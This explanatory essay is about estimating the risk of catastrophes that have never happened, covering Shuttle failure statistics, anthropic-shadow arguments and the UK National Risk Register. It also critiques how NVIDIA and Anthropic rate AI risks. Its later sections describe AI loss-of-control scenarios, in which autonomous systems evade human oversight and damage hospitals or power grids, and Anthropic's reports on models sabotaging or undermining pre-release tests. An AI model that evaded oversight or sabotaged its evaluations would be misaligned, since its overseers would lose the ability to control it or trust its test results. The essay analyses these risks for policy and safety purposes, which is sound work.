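The Shuttle's record was compatible even with the old rocket data that the Wiggins study's supervisors had set aside. By January 1986 NASA had fired 48 boosters on Shuttle flights without a catastrophic failure. The chance of 48 straight successes is 44% at the historical failure rate of 1 in 59, and 24% at the rate of 1 in 34. So the clean record gave little reason to think that the new boosters were any better than the old ones.

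The count of flights leaves out other evidence from those flights. On several of them, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, which the design did not allow for, and officials took the Shuttle's survival as a sign of safety. Feynman compared this with Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. On one flight, the deepest erosion was only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman answered that if a beam in a new bridge cracks under its expected load, the design has failed, even if the crack runs only a third of the way through.

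Whether a record is clean also depends on the definition of failure. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Some of the Shuttle's engine blades had cracked, but NASA came to count only a complete break as a failure, so by its definition no engine had failed.

### What the later flights showed

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia. Johnson (2012), in *JSC S&MA Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, attributes the loss of Columbia on 1 February 2003 to debris that damaged its heat protection during ascent. Two losses in 135 flights is 1.5%, or about 1 in 68. If the risk per flight were 1 in 100, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would be 39%, and if it were 1 in 100,000, the chance would be about one in a million.

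A study completed for NASA in December 1988, after the loss of Challenger, put the chance of losing a Shuttle between launch and the release of its payload at 1 in 78, give or take a factor of two. The estimated risk had risen roughly a thousandfold since 1985 because people at NASA had changed how they estimated it and what they knew, not because the Shuttle had become that much more dangerous.

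The early flights were much more dangerous than the average of 1 in 68 suggests. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, estimated the risk at important points in the programme from NASA's most recent risk model and 30 years of flight experience. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, give her result for the first flight as 1 in 12. A press report reproduced on collectSPACE, a space history website, gives a NASA study's figures as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16.

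If these figures are right, the 24 flights without a loss were lucky. The chance of getting through all of them was about 12% if the risk stayed at 1 in 12, and about 7% on the press report's numbers. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 would then have been roughly ten times too low for the early flights, and management's about 10,000 times too low. The Laplace and Jeffreys estimates would also have been too low, by factors of about two to six, but the rule of three's upper limit of 11.7% was just high enough to include 1 in 9. However, the risk figures used for these comparisons come from a model built by people who knew which parts had failed.

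Benjamin and colleagues removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents and found that a detailed assessment just before the 25th flight would have predicted only about a fifth of the actual risk. Such underestimates are common for new rockets. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that risk assessments typically model a mature vehicle, after testing and flight experience have removed many early faults.

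Benjamin and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the early records of several launch vehicles, in which the risk halves about every 40 flights as engineers fix each fault that comes to light. But Hamlin found that the Shuttle improved in steps. Its risk barely changed over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main sources of danger, and fell substantially only after events such as the two accidents had exposed them. The total risk also rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank, to comply with a federal directive, because more debris began to hit the orbiter. Flights without a loss before that change were therefore weak evidence about the risk after it.

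### Why AI harms don't supply similar trials

All of these methods need countable trials that carry about the same risk and don't share a single cause of failure. Shuttle flights come close, since each one begins with a launch and ends with a landing. But James Ehl, a NASA safety official, told IEEE Spectrum that 28 flights had not given the agency 28 times as much data, because NASA had stopped collecting most of the data after the first development flights. The O-rings had also suffered more damage in cold weather, so the warm launches were poor evidence of the risk on the cold morning of Challenger's last launch.

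The risk of a catastrophe caused by AI can also be counted per model or per task. By the rule of three, 100 models without a catastrophe give a ceiling of 3% per model, and a billion tasks without one give a ceiling of 3 in a billion per task. The per-task ceiling is much smaller, but it has to be multiplied by the number of tasks. If the coming year brings as many models and tasks as the whole past, both ceilings allow for three catastrophes in that year. If the number of models and the number of tasks grow at different rates, the totals differ. Twenty new models would allow for 0.6 catastrophes, and ten billion new tasks would allow for 30.

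After a long record without failures, the other two formulas give a probability of at least one failure over an equally long future run of about 50% (Laplace) or 29% (Jeffreys), whatever the unit. They would give the same figures for a catastrophe caused by electric toothbrushes if future use were to equal all past use. The figures come from each formula's starting curve, so they are not evidence about toothbrushes or AI.

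The lack of similarity between trials is an even bigger problem than counting them. AI developers release new models every few months, and each can do things its predecessors could not. If the earlier models lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe, their record was bound to be clean, just as a thousand flights of an aeroplane that never leaves the atmosphere would not reveal the dangers of re-entry. The number of relevant trials for the newest model could then be close to zero, even if the industry has completed a billion tasks. A rocket engineer with no data on a new booster can at least use the records of 2,900 flights of older ones that work in much the same way. The AI tasks are also not independent, because the same model handles millions of them and a flaw in it would be present in every one.

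### Events that would leave no one to record them

The most extreme catastrophes would kill everyone, and nobody could find one in their own past, so a clean record may seem worthless as evidence. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people who rely on observed frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would leave no observers, including asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. They use "anthropic shadow" to mean the histories that nobody could observe.

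Their calculation needs two numbers, the chance P that a catastrophe happens in a given period and the chance Q that humanity survives it. The chance that survivors find a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The worked example in *Anthropic Shadow* uses a catastrophe with probability P = 0.5 and a probability Q = 0.1 that inhabitants survive it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, the catastrophe would strike 500, and 50 of those would still have inhabitants. The other 500 would have a quiet period. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, 50 would have a catastrophe on record, or 1 in 11, while the true chance is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times higher. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and *Anthropic Shadow* concludes that no one should have any confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly cause extinction.

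In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom had already tried to find a limit that avoids this problem. If cosmic catastrophes often sterilised whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed relatively late, which suggests that such events are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated a rate of at most one per billion years, with 99.9% confidence.

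Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no bias to correct. In his view, the 5.5 answers the wrong question. It compares a known risk with the record that survivors would probably see, whereas an assessor knows the record and wants the risk. Suppose the survivors' history covers n periods with k catastrophes, none of them fatal. The chance of exactly that history is

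(PQ)ᵏ (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = Qᵏ × Pᵏ (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The factor Qᵏ is the same for every value of P, so it doesn't affect how those values compare. The rest of the formula is the probability of k heads in n tosses of a biased coin, which is highest when P equals the observed frequency, k/n. A history of 11 periods with one survived catastrophe is about 72 times as likely if P is 1 in 11 as if P is 1 in 2. Survivors tend to see fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest, but survival over many periods is also evidence that the rate is low, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel.

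The shadow is intuitive because it resembles other cases of biased selection. Someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes catches only large fish, so the catch is not evidence about how many small fish are in the pond. Thomas adds that if someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its large holes would be good evidence that there are no small ones. The net can't catch small fish in either case, so that can't be what makes the evidence worthless. He also imagines a Martian who watches Earth and would have lived to record its destruction. The Martian should treat Earth's long survival as evidence of low risk, and an inhabitant of Earth who knows the same facts has no reason to disagree.

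Jessica Taylor reaches a similar conclusion about the Cold War in a blog post subtitled *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*. Suppose a cold war carried either a 99% or a 10% risk of extinction, and both seemed equally likely beforehand. Then 1% of the more dangerous worlds would survive, compared with 90% of the safer ones, so survivors should favour the safer kind by 90 to 1. She gets the same result under the two best-known theories of how to reason from one's own existence, one of which gives more weight to universes with more people. She also credits Michael Vassar with the point that a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, so if such wars were likely, people today should expect to find traces of earlier ones.

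The critics' argument seems stronger, since their result follows from ordinary probability theory. However, Thomas expects controversy over whether the usual rules for coin tosses still apply when the outcome changes how many people will ever exist. Defenders can also suppose that there are so many inhabited planets that somebody survives whatever the risk. But people on Earth know that their own planet survived, which is more specific evidence than knowing that some planet did.

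If the critics are right, survival is evidence like any other record without a catastrophe, and a longer record is stronger evidence. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*' existence to conclude that the risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. At the higher rate, humanity would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting so long, and at the lower rate about a 10% chance. That record doesn't limit the risk from dangers that people have only just created. If powerful AI systems have existed for five years, the same reasoning at the 95% level rules out only a yearly risk of extinction above 45%.

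## The UK National Risk Register: a new disease and loss of control of AI

The UK government rates national dangers by their probability over a set number of years, so officials can give a high rating to something that has never happened. Its National Risk Register lists serious risks to the country, including floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks. It is the public version of an internal document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The current edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026.

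The register gives an unprecedented pandemic, caused by a pathogen that nobody has identified yet, a high likelihood and the highest possible impact. Loss of control of AI, in which autonomous systems evade human oversight, is also unprecedented. The government's guide to the register gives no likelihood for it, because the government puts AI in a category of risk that it doesn't score.

### How a risk gets its score

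The department responsible for a risk first writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for it. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk after officials have discounted highly unlikely variations. The department then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the assessment period, and the percentage determines a score from 1 to 5.

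The assessment period is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious risks such as cyberattacks. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the period is shorter for malicious risks because these threats can change much more quickly.

For accidents and natural hazards, departments use data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and their targets' vulnerability, and express the result as a percentage. An attack that nobody has tried can therefore get a high score. This resembles the New Zealand option of rating the skill an attacker would need, but it also accounts for whether anyone wants to attack.

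Experts from industry, charities and universities challenge the scores. Each score has a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that might change the result. In the 2023 edition, the summary of each risk showed this rating as lines extending from a dot on a small matrix, much like the error bars that the Ministry of Defence suggests. The main matrix in the 2026 guide has only a number for each risk, so a reader who looks only at that matrix will see every estimate as equally firm.

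In 2023 the Cabinet Office also grouped some sensitive risks and plotted the average of their scores. Averages mislead on this scale because each step up multiplies the likelihood by about five. If one risk in a group has a 0.1% chance and scores 1, and another has a 30% chance and scores 5, their average score is 3. Readers will take that to mean a 1% to 5% chance, but the chance that at least one of them happens is about 30%.

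### The five bands as frequencies

A probability over a fixed period can be turned into a frequency with the formula for recurring events, if the rate is constant. The register's five likelihood bands then look like this:

| Score | Chance in the assessment period | Accidents and natural hazards (five years) | Malicious risks (two years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Over 25% | More than once in 17 years | More than once in 7 years |
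| 4 | 5% to 25% | Once in 17 to 97 years | Once in 7 to 39 years |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Once in 97 to 500 years | Once in 39 to 200 years |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Once in 500 to 2,500 years | Once in 200 to 1,000 years |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Less than once in 2,500 years | Less than once in 1,000 years |

The 2026 guide calls a score of 4 "High", but a natural hazard with that score happens less than once every ten years, so it would be Very Low, the lowest band, on NIST's frequency wording. The register's top band also overlaps with NIST's lowest. An event that happens once every ten years on average has a 39% chance of happening within five years, so a flood with a 30% chance over five years would get the highest score from the government and the lowest from a company that used NIST's scale.

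The words for these bands also vary within government. The yardstick UK intelligence analysts use to put percentages into words defines "highly unlikely" as a chance of roughly 10% to 20%, so a pandemic with a 15% chance would be "High" in the register and "highly unlikely" in an intelligence report.

The Cabinet Office says it starts the top band at only 25% because all the risks in the assessment are relatively unlikely. This makes sense for a list of national emergencies, nearly all of which would fall at the bottom of NIST's scale. A company that used the Cabinet Office's bands for disk errors and warehouse fires would rate nearly all of them at the top. Problems arise when someone moves a rating from one scale to the other. The register's intended readers include businesses, and a business that converts the government's "High" rating for a pandemic into a frequency for its own matrix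 may have to enter it as "rare".

### What the entry rule leaves out

A risk needs some evidence behind it to enter the assessment. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has published part of the method for an earlier edition of the internal assessment, which the UK government had marked as sensitive. To qualify, a risk had to have a credible possibility of happening in the next two years, which generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. For an attack, credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out, and that the UK was vulnerable to it, was enough.

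This rule gives the lowest band a lower limit, which NIST's lowest band lacks. A 1 in 100,000 chance per year is about 0.005% over five years, so a natural hazard that just qualified would be 40 times less likely than one at the top of the band. The document misprints 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million. A department that relied on the percentage would have included risks up to a hundred times less likely than the intended limit.

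Officials put proposed risks that did not qualify for the assessment on a list of "risks under review". A risk could be left out because it was too unlikely, its impact was too small to challenge central government, or its description was too specific to assess. It could also be left out because there was not enough evidence to assess it or because its impact resembled that of a more likely risk already in the assessment, and these two reasons matter more for unprecedented events.

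Like ISO's four-column matrix, this rule keeps a risk without evidence out of the lowest band. But readers can't tell a risk that officials couldn't assess from one they judged negligible, because neither appears.

The rule about similar impacts follows from the purpose of the assessment, which is to give the government a set of scenarios that covers the common consequences of emergencies, such as loss of power or large numbers of casualties, whatever the cause. Hospitals need generators in a blackout whether a storm or an AI system caused it. However, grouping emergencies by their consequences only helps with the response. Stopping an AI system from causing a blackout requires largely different measures from protecting power lines against storms, and a planner who sees only the storm scenario has no reason to think about how to stop the AI system.

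The matrix also affects how much planning a risk gets. Under the earlier method, officials could use it to sort risks into red, amber, yellow and green. Red risks were likely to need their own plans, while generic plans could cover the consequences of others. A risk that is scored too low can therefore end up without its own plan, as well as being ranked too low.

### Influenza and new diseases before 2020

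Before Covid-19, the UK government's likelihood ratings for infectious disease depended heavily on the scenario it chose. Its *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 2* (2015) had two scenarios for human disease. One was an influenza pandemic, which experts agreed was highly likely to happen again. It could infect half the population and cause between 20,000 and 750,000 additional deaths. The other was a new or emerging disease that would infect around 2,000 people and kill about 100. The government considered the likelihood of a new disease spreading to the UK to be low, although scientists had identified more than 30 new or newly recognised infections around the world in the previous 25 years.

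About 5% of the people infected with the new disease would die, compared with at most 2.3% for influenza (750,000 deaths among the roughly 32 million people who make up half the population). The new disease had the lower death toll only because officials assumed it would infect about one person in 32,000, while influenza would infect half the country. If the new disease had also infected half the population, a 5% death rate would have meant 1.6 million deaths.

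Past cases gave the assumption some support. Influenza has caused pandemics for centuries, while SARS, a coronavirus disease that appeared in Asia in 2002 and was the government's example of a new disease, had been contained. But the scenario described only one way that a new disease could behave, and no scenario covered a new virus that spread as easily as influenza. Covid-19, which was caused by such a virus, has killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, over 2,000 times the toll in the new-disease scenario but well inside the range for influenza.

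The influenza scenario gave a fair idea of the scale of Covid-19, so planning for common consequences could have helped hospitals and morgues. But the government had planned to stockpile influenza antivirals for half the population, and these drugs don't work against a coronavirus. It also said that its plans for SARS and pandemic influenza would provide the basis for dealing with any new disease, although SARS had spread much less than Covid-19 would and influenza is caused by a different virus.

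The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised officials for relying too heavily on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic, and for planning more to cope with a disease's effects than to stop its spread. It recommended that the government move away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk.

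A House of Lords committee had already criticised the whole method in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). It thought the government paid too little attention to unlikely events with very severe effects and kept too much of its assessment secret.

The government has accepted part of this criticism. In an update on the Inquiry's recommendations, the UK government (2025) described extensive reforms to the internal assessment and said it had to go further. The 2023 method allows extra scenarios where a risk's impacts or the planning for it would differ substantially, and the 2026 edition has three for flooding. But the 2026 guide still presents the reasonable worst-case scenario as the basis for planning.

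### A pathogen nobody has identified

The 2026 edition rates the chance of a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen at 5% to 25% over five years, and its impact as catastrophic. In this scenario, up to half the population falls ill. Officials call the pathogen "disease X", a term the World Health Organization uses for a possible future pandemic from an unknown cause. Smaller outbreaks of emerging diseases such as Ebola have a separate entry.

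Disease X is unprecedented in the strictest sense, since nobody knows what it is. It can still have a likelihood because the government describes it broadly enough for past pandemics to count as precedents. By the usual count, there were four influenza pandemics between 1900 and 2015 (in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009), which implies a 16% chance of at least one in any five years. Adding Covid-19 and the years to 2026 raises this to 18%.

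Both figures belong in the same band, so the estimated rate of pandemics hardly changed after Covid-19 arrived, but the scenario did. In 2015 officials asked separately about influenza, which had a long record of pandemics, and about new diseases, which had mostly caused small outbreaks. They could have asked how likely a pandemic was, without specifying the virus, and reached a figure close to today's.

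The four influenza pandemics differed greatly in severity, and the one in 2009 was mild, so the chance of a pandemic as bad as the scenario is lower than 18%, though it may still be above 5%. To estimate it, an assessor would need to look at how the severity of past pandemics varied, and five cases are very few for that.

### AI as a chronic risk

The government divides risks into acute and chronic. Acute risks are discrete events that need an emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are continuous challenges that erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. The 2026 guide's examples of chronic risks include climate change, resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, and "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence".

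Officials removed chronic risks from the internal assessment in 2022 and from the public register in 2023. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, responded that removing them made it important to assess them promptly and thoroughly, and that the assessment should cover extreme risks over 15 to 25 years. The government then produced a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks and gives none of them a probability. It argues that traditional probabilistic assessment is less effective for these risks because they are systemic and enduring. For each one, officials collected evidence on the current situation, developed possible futures in workshops and mapped the links to other risks.

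The analysis has a four-page chapter on AI that focuses on the most capable models. It covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, lost jobs, easier cyberattacks and a possible arms race between countries. It also mentions that criminals or others might use AI to design biological weapons. It warns that progress could outpace safety measures, but it doesn't discuss loss of control.

In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent member of Parliament, asked whether the next edition of the register would include loss of control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied on 25 February in the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but did not say whether it would. He wrote that the government keeps all risks in the register under review, and that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has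 its own AI risk register, which covers national security, defence, the economy and society and includes loss-of-control scenarios. He gave no likelihood for any of these scenarios.

Another question that month was about how the government coordinates its preparations for loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, replied on 5 March in the department's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that many experts take the possibility seriously. He also described research at the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and a fund of up to £27 million for research into keeping AI systems under control. He did not name any mechanism for coordinating departments.

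The July edition of the register added seven risks. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), they include interference in elections and other democratic processes, and cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. Neither this announcement nor the guide mentions loss of control as a new risk. AI appears instead as something that makes other risks worse. For example, according to the guide, AI can automate cyberattacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. Departments must show how chronic risks, including AI, affect the acute risks they assess.

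### Should loss of control have a score?

The best reason for leaving out loss of control of AI is that the register is a planning tool, which the Cabinet Office stresses is not intended to predict the future. Emergency planners need to know how many people may need shelter or hospital beds, and for how long, and there is no agreed scenario for loss of control that would supply those numbers. If officials invented one, planners could give a guess about AI the same weight as a flood estimate based on decades of river measurements.

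The current arrangement also avoids the main fault of the oil industry's matrix, because officials have left loss of control without a likelihood band instead of putting it in the lowest one. They have assigned the scenarios to the department that knows most about AI. Much of the harm from AI may come through existing risks such as cyberattacks, in which case a higher likelihood rating for those risks would capture some of the harm without counting it twice.

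These points are reasonable, but the chronic category is a poor fit for loss of control of AI. An autonomous system that escaped its operators and damaged hospitals or power networks would meet the government's definition of an acute risk, because the harm could arrive within hours and require a response. In 2023 the Cabinet Office wrote that the implications of AI span chronic and acute risks. The government does not score chronic risks because they are enduring and systemic, which describes lost jobs and biased decisions much better than a sudden loss of control.

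The register already scores other risks that lack a precedent, including Disease X and a total failure of the national power grid. The guide describes the grid failure as "highly unlikely" but still possible, and officials have used the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal to improve that scenario. For attacks, they already have a method that needs no past frequency. The evidence for an AI scenario would be weaker than for a power cut, but the register can show that with a low confidence rating and long uncertainty lines, which would give a local planner more information than no entry.

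In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. The register uses the same period for accidents, so an estimate of 10% would fall in the same band as disease X. However, the experts' estimates cover harm anywhere in the world, while the register mainly scores effects on the UK. *Frontier AI Risks*, a report by the UK's Turing Institute, lists loss of meaningful human control among five priority threats and finds "broad consensus" that catastrophic AI risk is a realistic possibility, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*. That consensus is not enough for a department to choose between a likelihood of 0.5% and one of 15%.

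A separate AI register can cover the subject in more detail than one entry among 95, but it makes AI risks harder to compare with others. The common scale exists so that planners can compare dangers and decide what to do first. The National Risk Register is also the one that emergency services, local authorities and businesses use. If loss-of-control scenarios appear only in a science department's register, a hospital that plans from the national one may never consider them.

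The government has since started to treat loss of control as a risk that needs an emergency response. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to major AI agent incidents, which could unfold faster and more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. It also promised to look at near-miss reporting and at changes to a cybersecurity bill to cover systems that evade human oversight. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a cabinet committee on AI and warned that AI might soon improve itself in ways people couldn't guarantee to control (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

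Burnham also had the AI Security Institute publish a letter it had written to him about the risks. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. With safeguards this weak, loss of control would rate well above "Rare" on Paladin Risk's scale, but a department using the register's method would also have to estimate how often a system will try to evade the safeguards and how much damage would follow.

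Officials who wanted to add the risk would also have to decide whether to classify it as malicious. If an AI system evades its operators by mistake or through bad training, no person intends harm, so the five-year period for accidents would apply. But attacks are assessed over two years because the threat changes quickly, which is just as true of AI, and the system may behave much like an attacker. The choice could change the score, because a constant risk of 10% over five years scores 4, or "High", but the same risk is about 4% over two years, which scores 3.

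## How two AI developers rate harms that have not happened: NVIDIA and Anthropic

The UK government does not have to publish a likelihood for loss of control of AI, but AI developers have to decide whether each new model is safe enough to use and release. Many now publish policies that describe how they do this. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including those of NVIDIA and Anthropic. NVIDIA, best known for its AI chips, multiplies scores for likelihood, severity and how hard a problem is to spot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes a long argument and sums it up in a phrase such as "very low".

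### NVIDIA's score out of 64

NVIDIA's method, which applies from August 2025, gives each hazard of a product a score between 1 and 64. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, give the formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency stands for likelihood, the first bracket for severity and the second for what NVIDIA calls observability. The levels are:

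| Part of the score | Factor | Levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood | Frequency | High probability 4, medium 3, low 2, very low 1 |
| Severity | Duration | Permanent 2, intermittent 1, transient 0.5 |
| Severity | Speed of onset | Instantaneous 2, rapid 1, gradual 0.5 |
| Observability | Detectability | Latent fault 2, hard to detect 1, easily detectable 0.5 |
| Observability | Predictability | Random 2, uniform 1, localised 0.5 |

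The likelihood levels have no percentages or time periods attached, so assessors have only the words to go on.

The worst hazard on this scale is permanent, instantaneous, hidden and random. If nothing like it has ever happened and assessors rate its probability very low, it scores 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16. A hazard with a high probability and middle ratings on everything else also scores 4 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 16.

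Some trivial problems score higher than the unprecedented catastrophe's 16 points. Suppose a shop's chatbot often gives customers the wrong opening hours. The fault has a high probability (4), comes and goes (1), takes effect at once (2), is easy to detect (0.5) and occurs at random (2), so it scores 4 × (1 + 2) × (0.5 + 2) = 30. Of the 324 possible combinations of levels, 95 score more than 16.

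This happens partly because NVIDIA's severity score measures only how long a harm lasts and how suddenly it starts, not how many people it affects. A permanent, instantaneous injury therefore scores 4 whether it happens to one person or a million. The oil industry's matrix, by contrast, separates a single death from several.

The likelihood scores give rare catastrophes much more weight than real probabilities would. If "high" meant a 1 in 2 chance and "very low" meant 1 in 10,000, the probabilities would differ by a factor of 5,000 but the scores by only a factor of four. A hazard in the lowest band therefore gets a quarter of its maximum score. It would get the same score at 1 in 10 million, so the scale can't distinguish remote hazards from urgent ones within that band.

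Simkin and colleagues write that the exact size of one risk gives little insight and that comparing risks across models and types of risk is far more valuable. That is a sensible aim, but the comparison goes wrong when a catastrophe gets the same rating as an ordinary fault.

NVIDIA also scores each hazard again after engineers have added controls. In its template for a model that could spread disinformation, the risk falls from 49 to 5 once they block toxic prompts, limit how fast people can use the model and put hidden watermarks in its output. No combination of NVIDIA's levels gives 49. The nearest possible score is 48, and these controls can reduce that to 5 only if the likelihood drops to "very low". So a rating in this bottom band can also depend on a judgment about how well a filter works, and for a new kind of attack there is as little past evidence for that judgment as for the likelihood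 itself.

### Frontier models skip the queue

NVIDIA addresses this problem by basing the attention a model gets on more than the score. Before anyone scores a hazard, a preliminary assessment rates the model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings places it in one of five categories. A model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities goes into the top category, as does an agent that acts without a user's approval.

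A model in the top category needs a detailed assessment and the approval of an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. These requirements don't depend on likelihood, so they apply to a powerful model even if its dangers are rated as rare. A business unit leader can approve a model in the next category down. Below that, engineers document their own results.

The second safeguard concerns the list of hazards. NVIDIA keeps a repository of possible hazards, built partly from databases of past AI incidents, and Simkin and colleagues consider it suitable for models with known capabilities and a known use. For frontier models, they say, assessors also have to consider "speculative risks that may or may not be present", and testers will put these models through extreme but plausible scenarios. They name cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination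 as potential hazards, but not loss of control, although NVIDIA treats high autonomy as a reason for concern.

These measures improve on a bare matrix, but they have gaps. The committee is part of NVIDIA, so at best it is independent of the product team. The catastrophe again scores 16 in the detailed assessment the committee receives, and NVIDIA names no score at which the committee must refuse. A team can also move a model down a category by testing it within a well-defined set of conditions and technically restricting it to those conditions. That is reasonable if the restriction holds, but the decision then goes to a business unit leader instead of the committee.

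NVIDIA says it isn't developing frontier models, which it defines as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. There has therefore been little chance to test whether its rules for such models work.

### Anthropic's words

Anthropic rates the risk that its models cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which roughly means pursuing aims or taking actions that their developers and users would reject. It gave its first rating in October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) described the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating covered misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. The report was practice for duties that Anthropic might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more capable models.

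| Published | Models | Anthropic's rating | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible | METR agreed that the risk was low |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | METR agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| August 2026 | Models up to mid-July, including the unreleased "Model 2" | Low | Anthropic's oversight trust could have requested a review but had not |

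The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's earlier rating, in February, was "very low". Anthropic then issued an *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, and three days later it clarified that parts of the update covered only failures similar to those it had found in that model, not all future alignment risks. It published the last rating on 14 August, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

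Each headline rating is a phrase without a percentage, which makes ratings hard to compare. In the first outside review, METR (2025) wrote that it agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was "low", although Anthropic had called it very low. This was probably a loose choice of words, but ten months later the change from "very low" to "low" was treated as news.

Anthropic's wording also conflicts with other scales, as the government's "High" for a pandemic does. On NIST's frequency scale, "Low" means between once a year and once every ten years, but Anthropic doesn't mean that it expects a catastrophe within ten years.

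Anthropic's word isn't even a likelihood. According to a detailed commentary by the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report defines the risk as the total expected harm, after safeguards, from misaligned computations. It divides misalignment into the kind Anthropic already knows about, unknown kinds that would appear across a broad range of situations, and unknown kinds that only particular circumstances would trigger. For each kind, the risk is the product of three numbers:

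chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

This is a good definition, because a small chance of an enormous harm can still be a large risk. If a catastrophe meant a million deaths, a 0.1% chance of it would amount to 1,000 expected deaths, which most people wouldn't call low. But Anthropic describes the terms with words like "low" and "very unlikely", and "very unlikely" can't be multiplied by "catastrophic".

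### What the ratings rest on

Anthropic's February *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 relied partly on the track record of earlier models. It also drew on the incentives that training creates and on the difficulty researchers have had in deliberately producing models that are coherently or subtly misaligned. The report described tests of the model's behaviour before release and gave reasons to think the model could not undermine those tests, including the model's limited reliability on complex tasks.

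Some of this evidence does not depend on a past catastrophe. Researchers who try and fail to build a dangerous model learn something about the future risk. A model's unreliability on complex tasks is also evidence that harm is unlikely, but this evidence weakens with each release, even if nothing goes wrong, because new models tend to be better at long, complicated work.

METR (2026) agreed with the "very low but not negligible" rating in its review of the February version, but thought several of the supporting claims needed more analysis and experiments. It also said it was confident partly because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability.

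By the rule of three, five weeks without a catastrophe rule out only a rate above three catastrophes in five weeks. Weeks without any major incident are stronger evidence, because smaller incidents should be more common than catastrophes. If, for illustration, a dangerously misaligned model caused a hundred major incidents for every catastrophe, five weeks without a major incident would limit the rate of catastrophes to about 0.3 a year, or a 27% chance in a year. That is still far too high to call very low, so the case for a very low likelihood must depend almost entirely on the other arguments.

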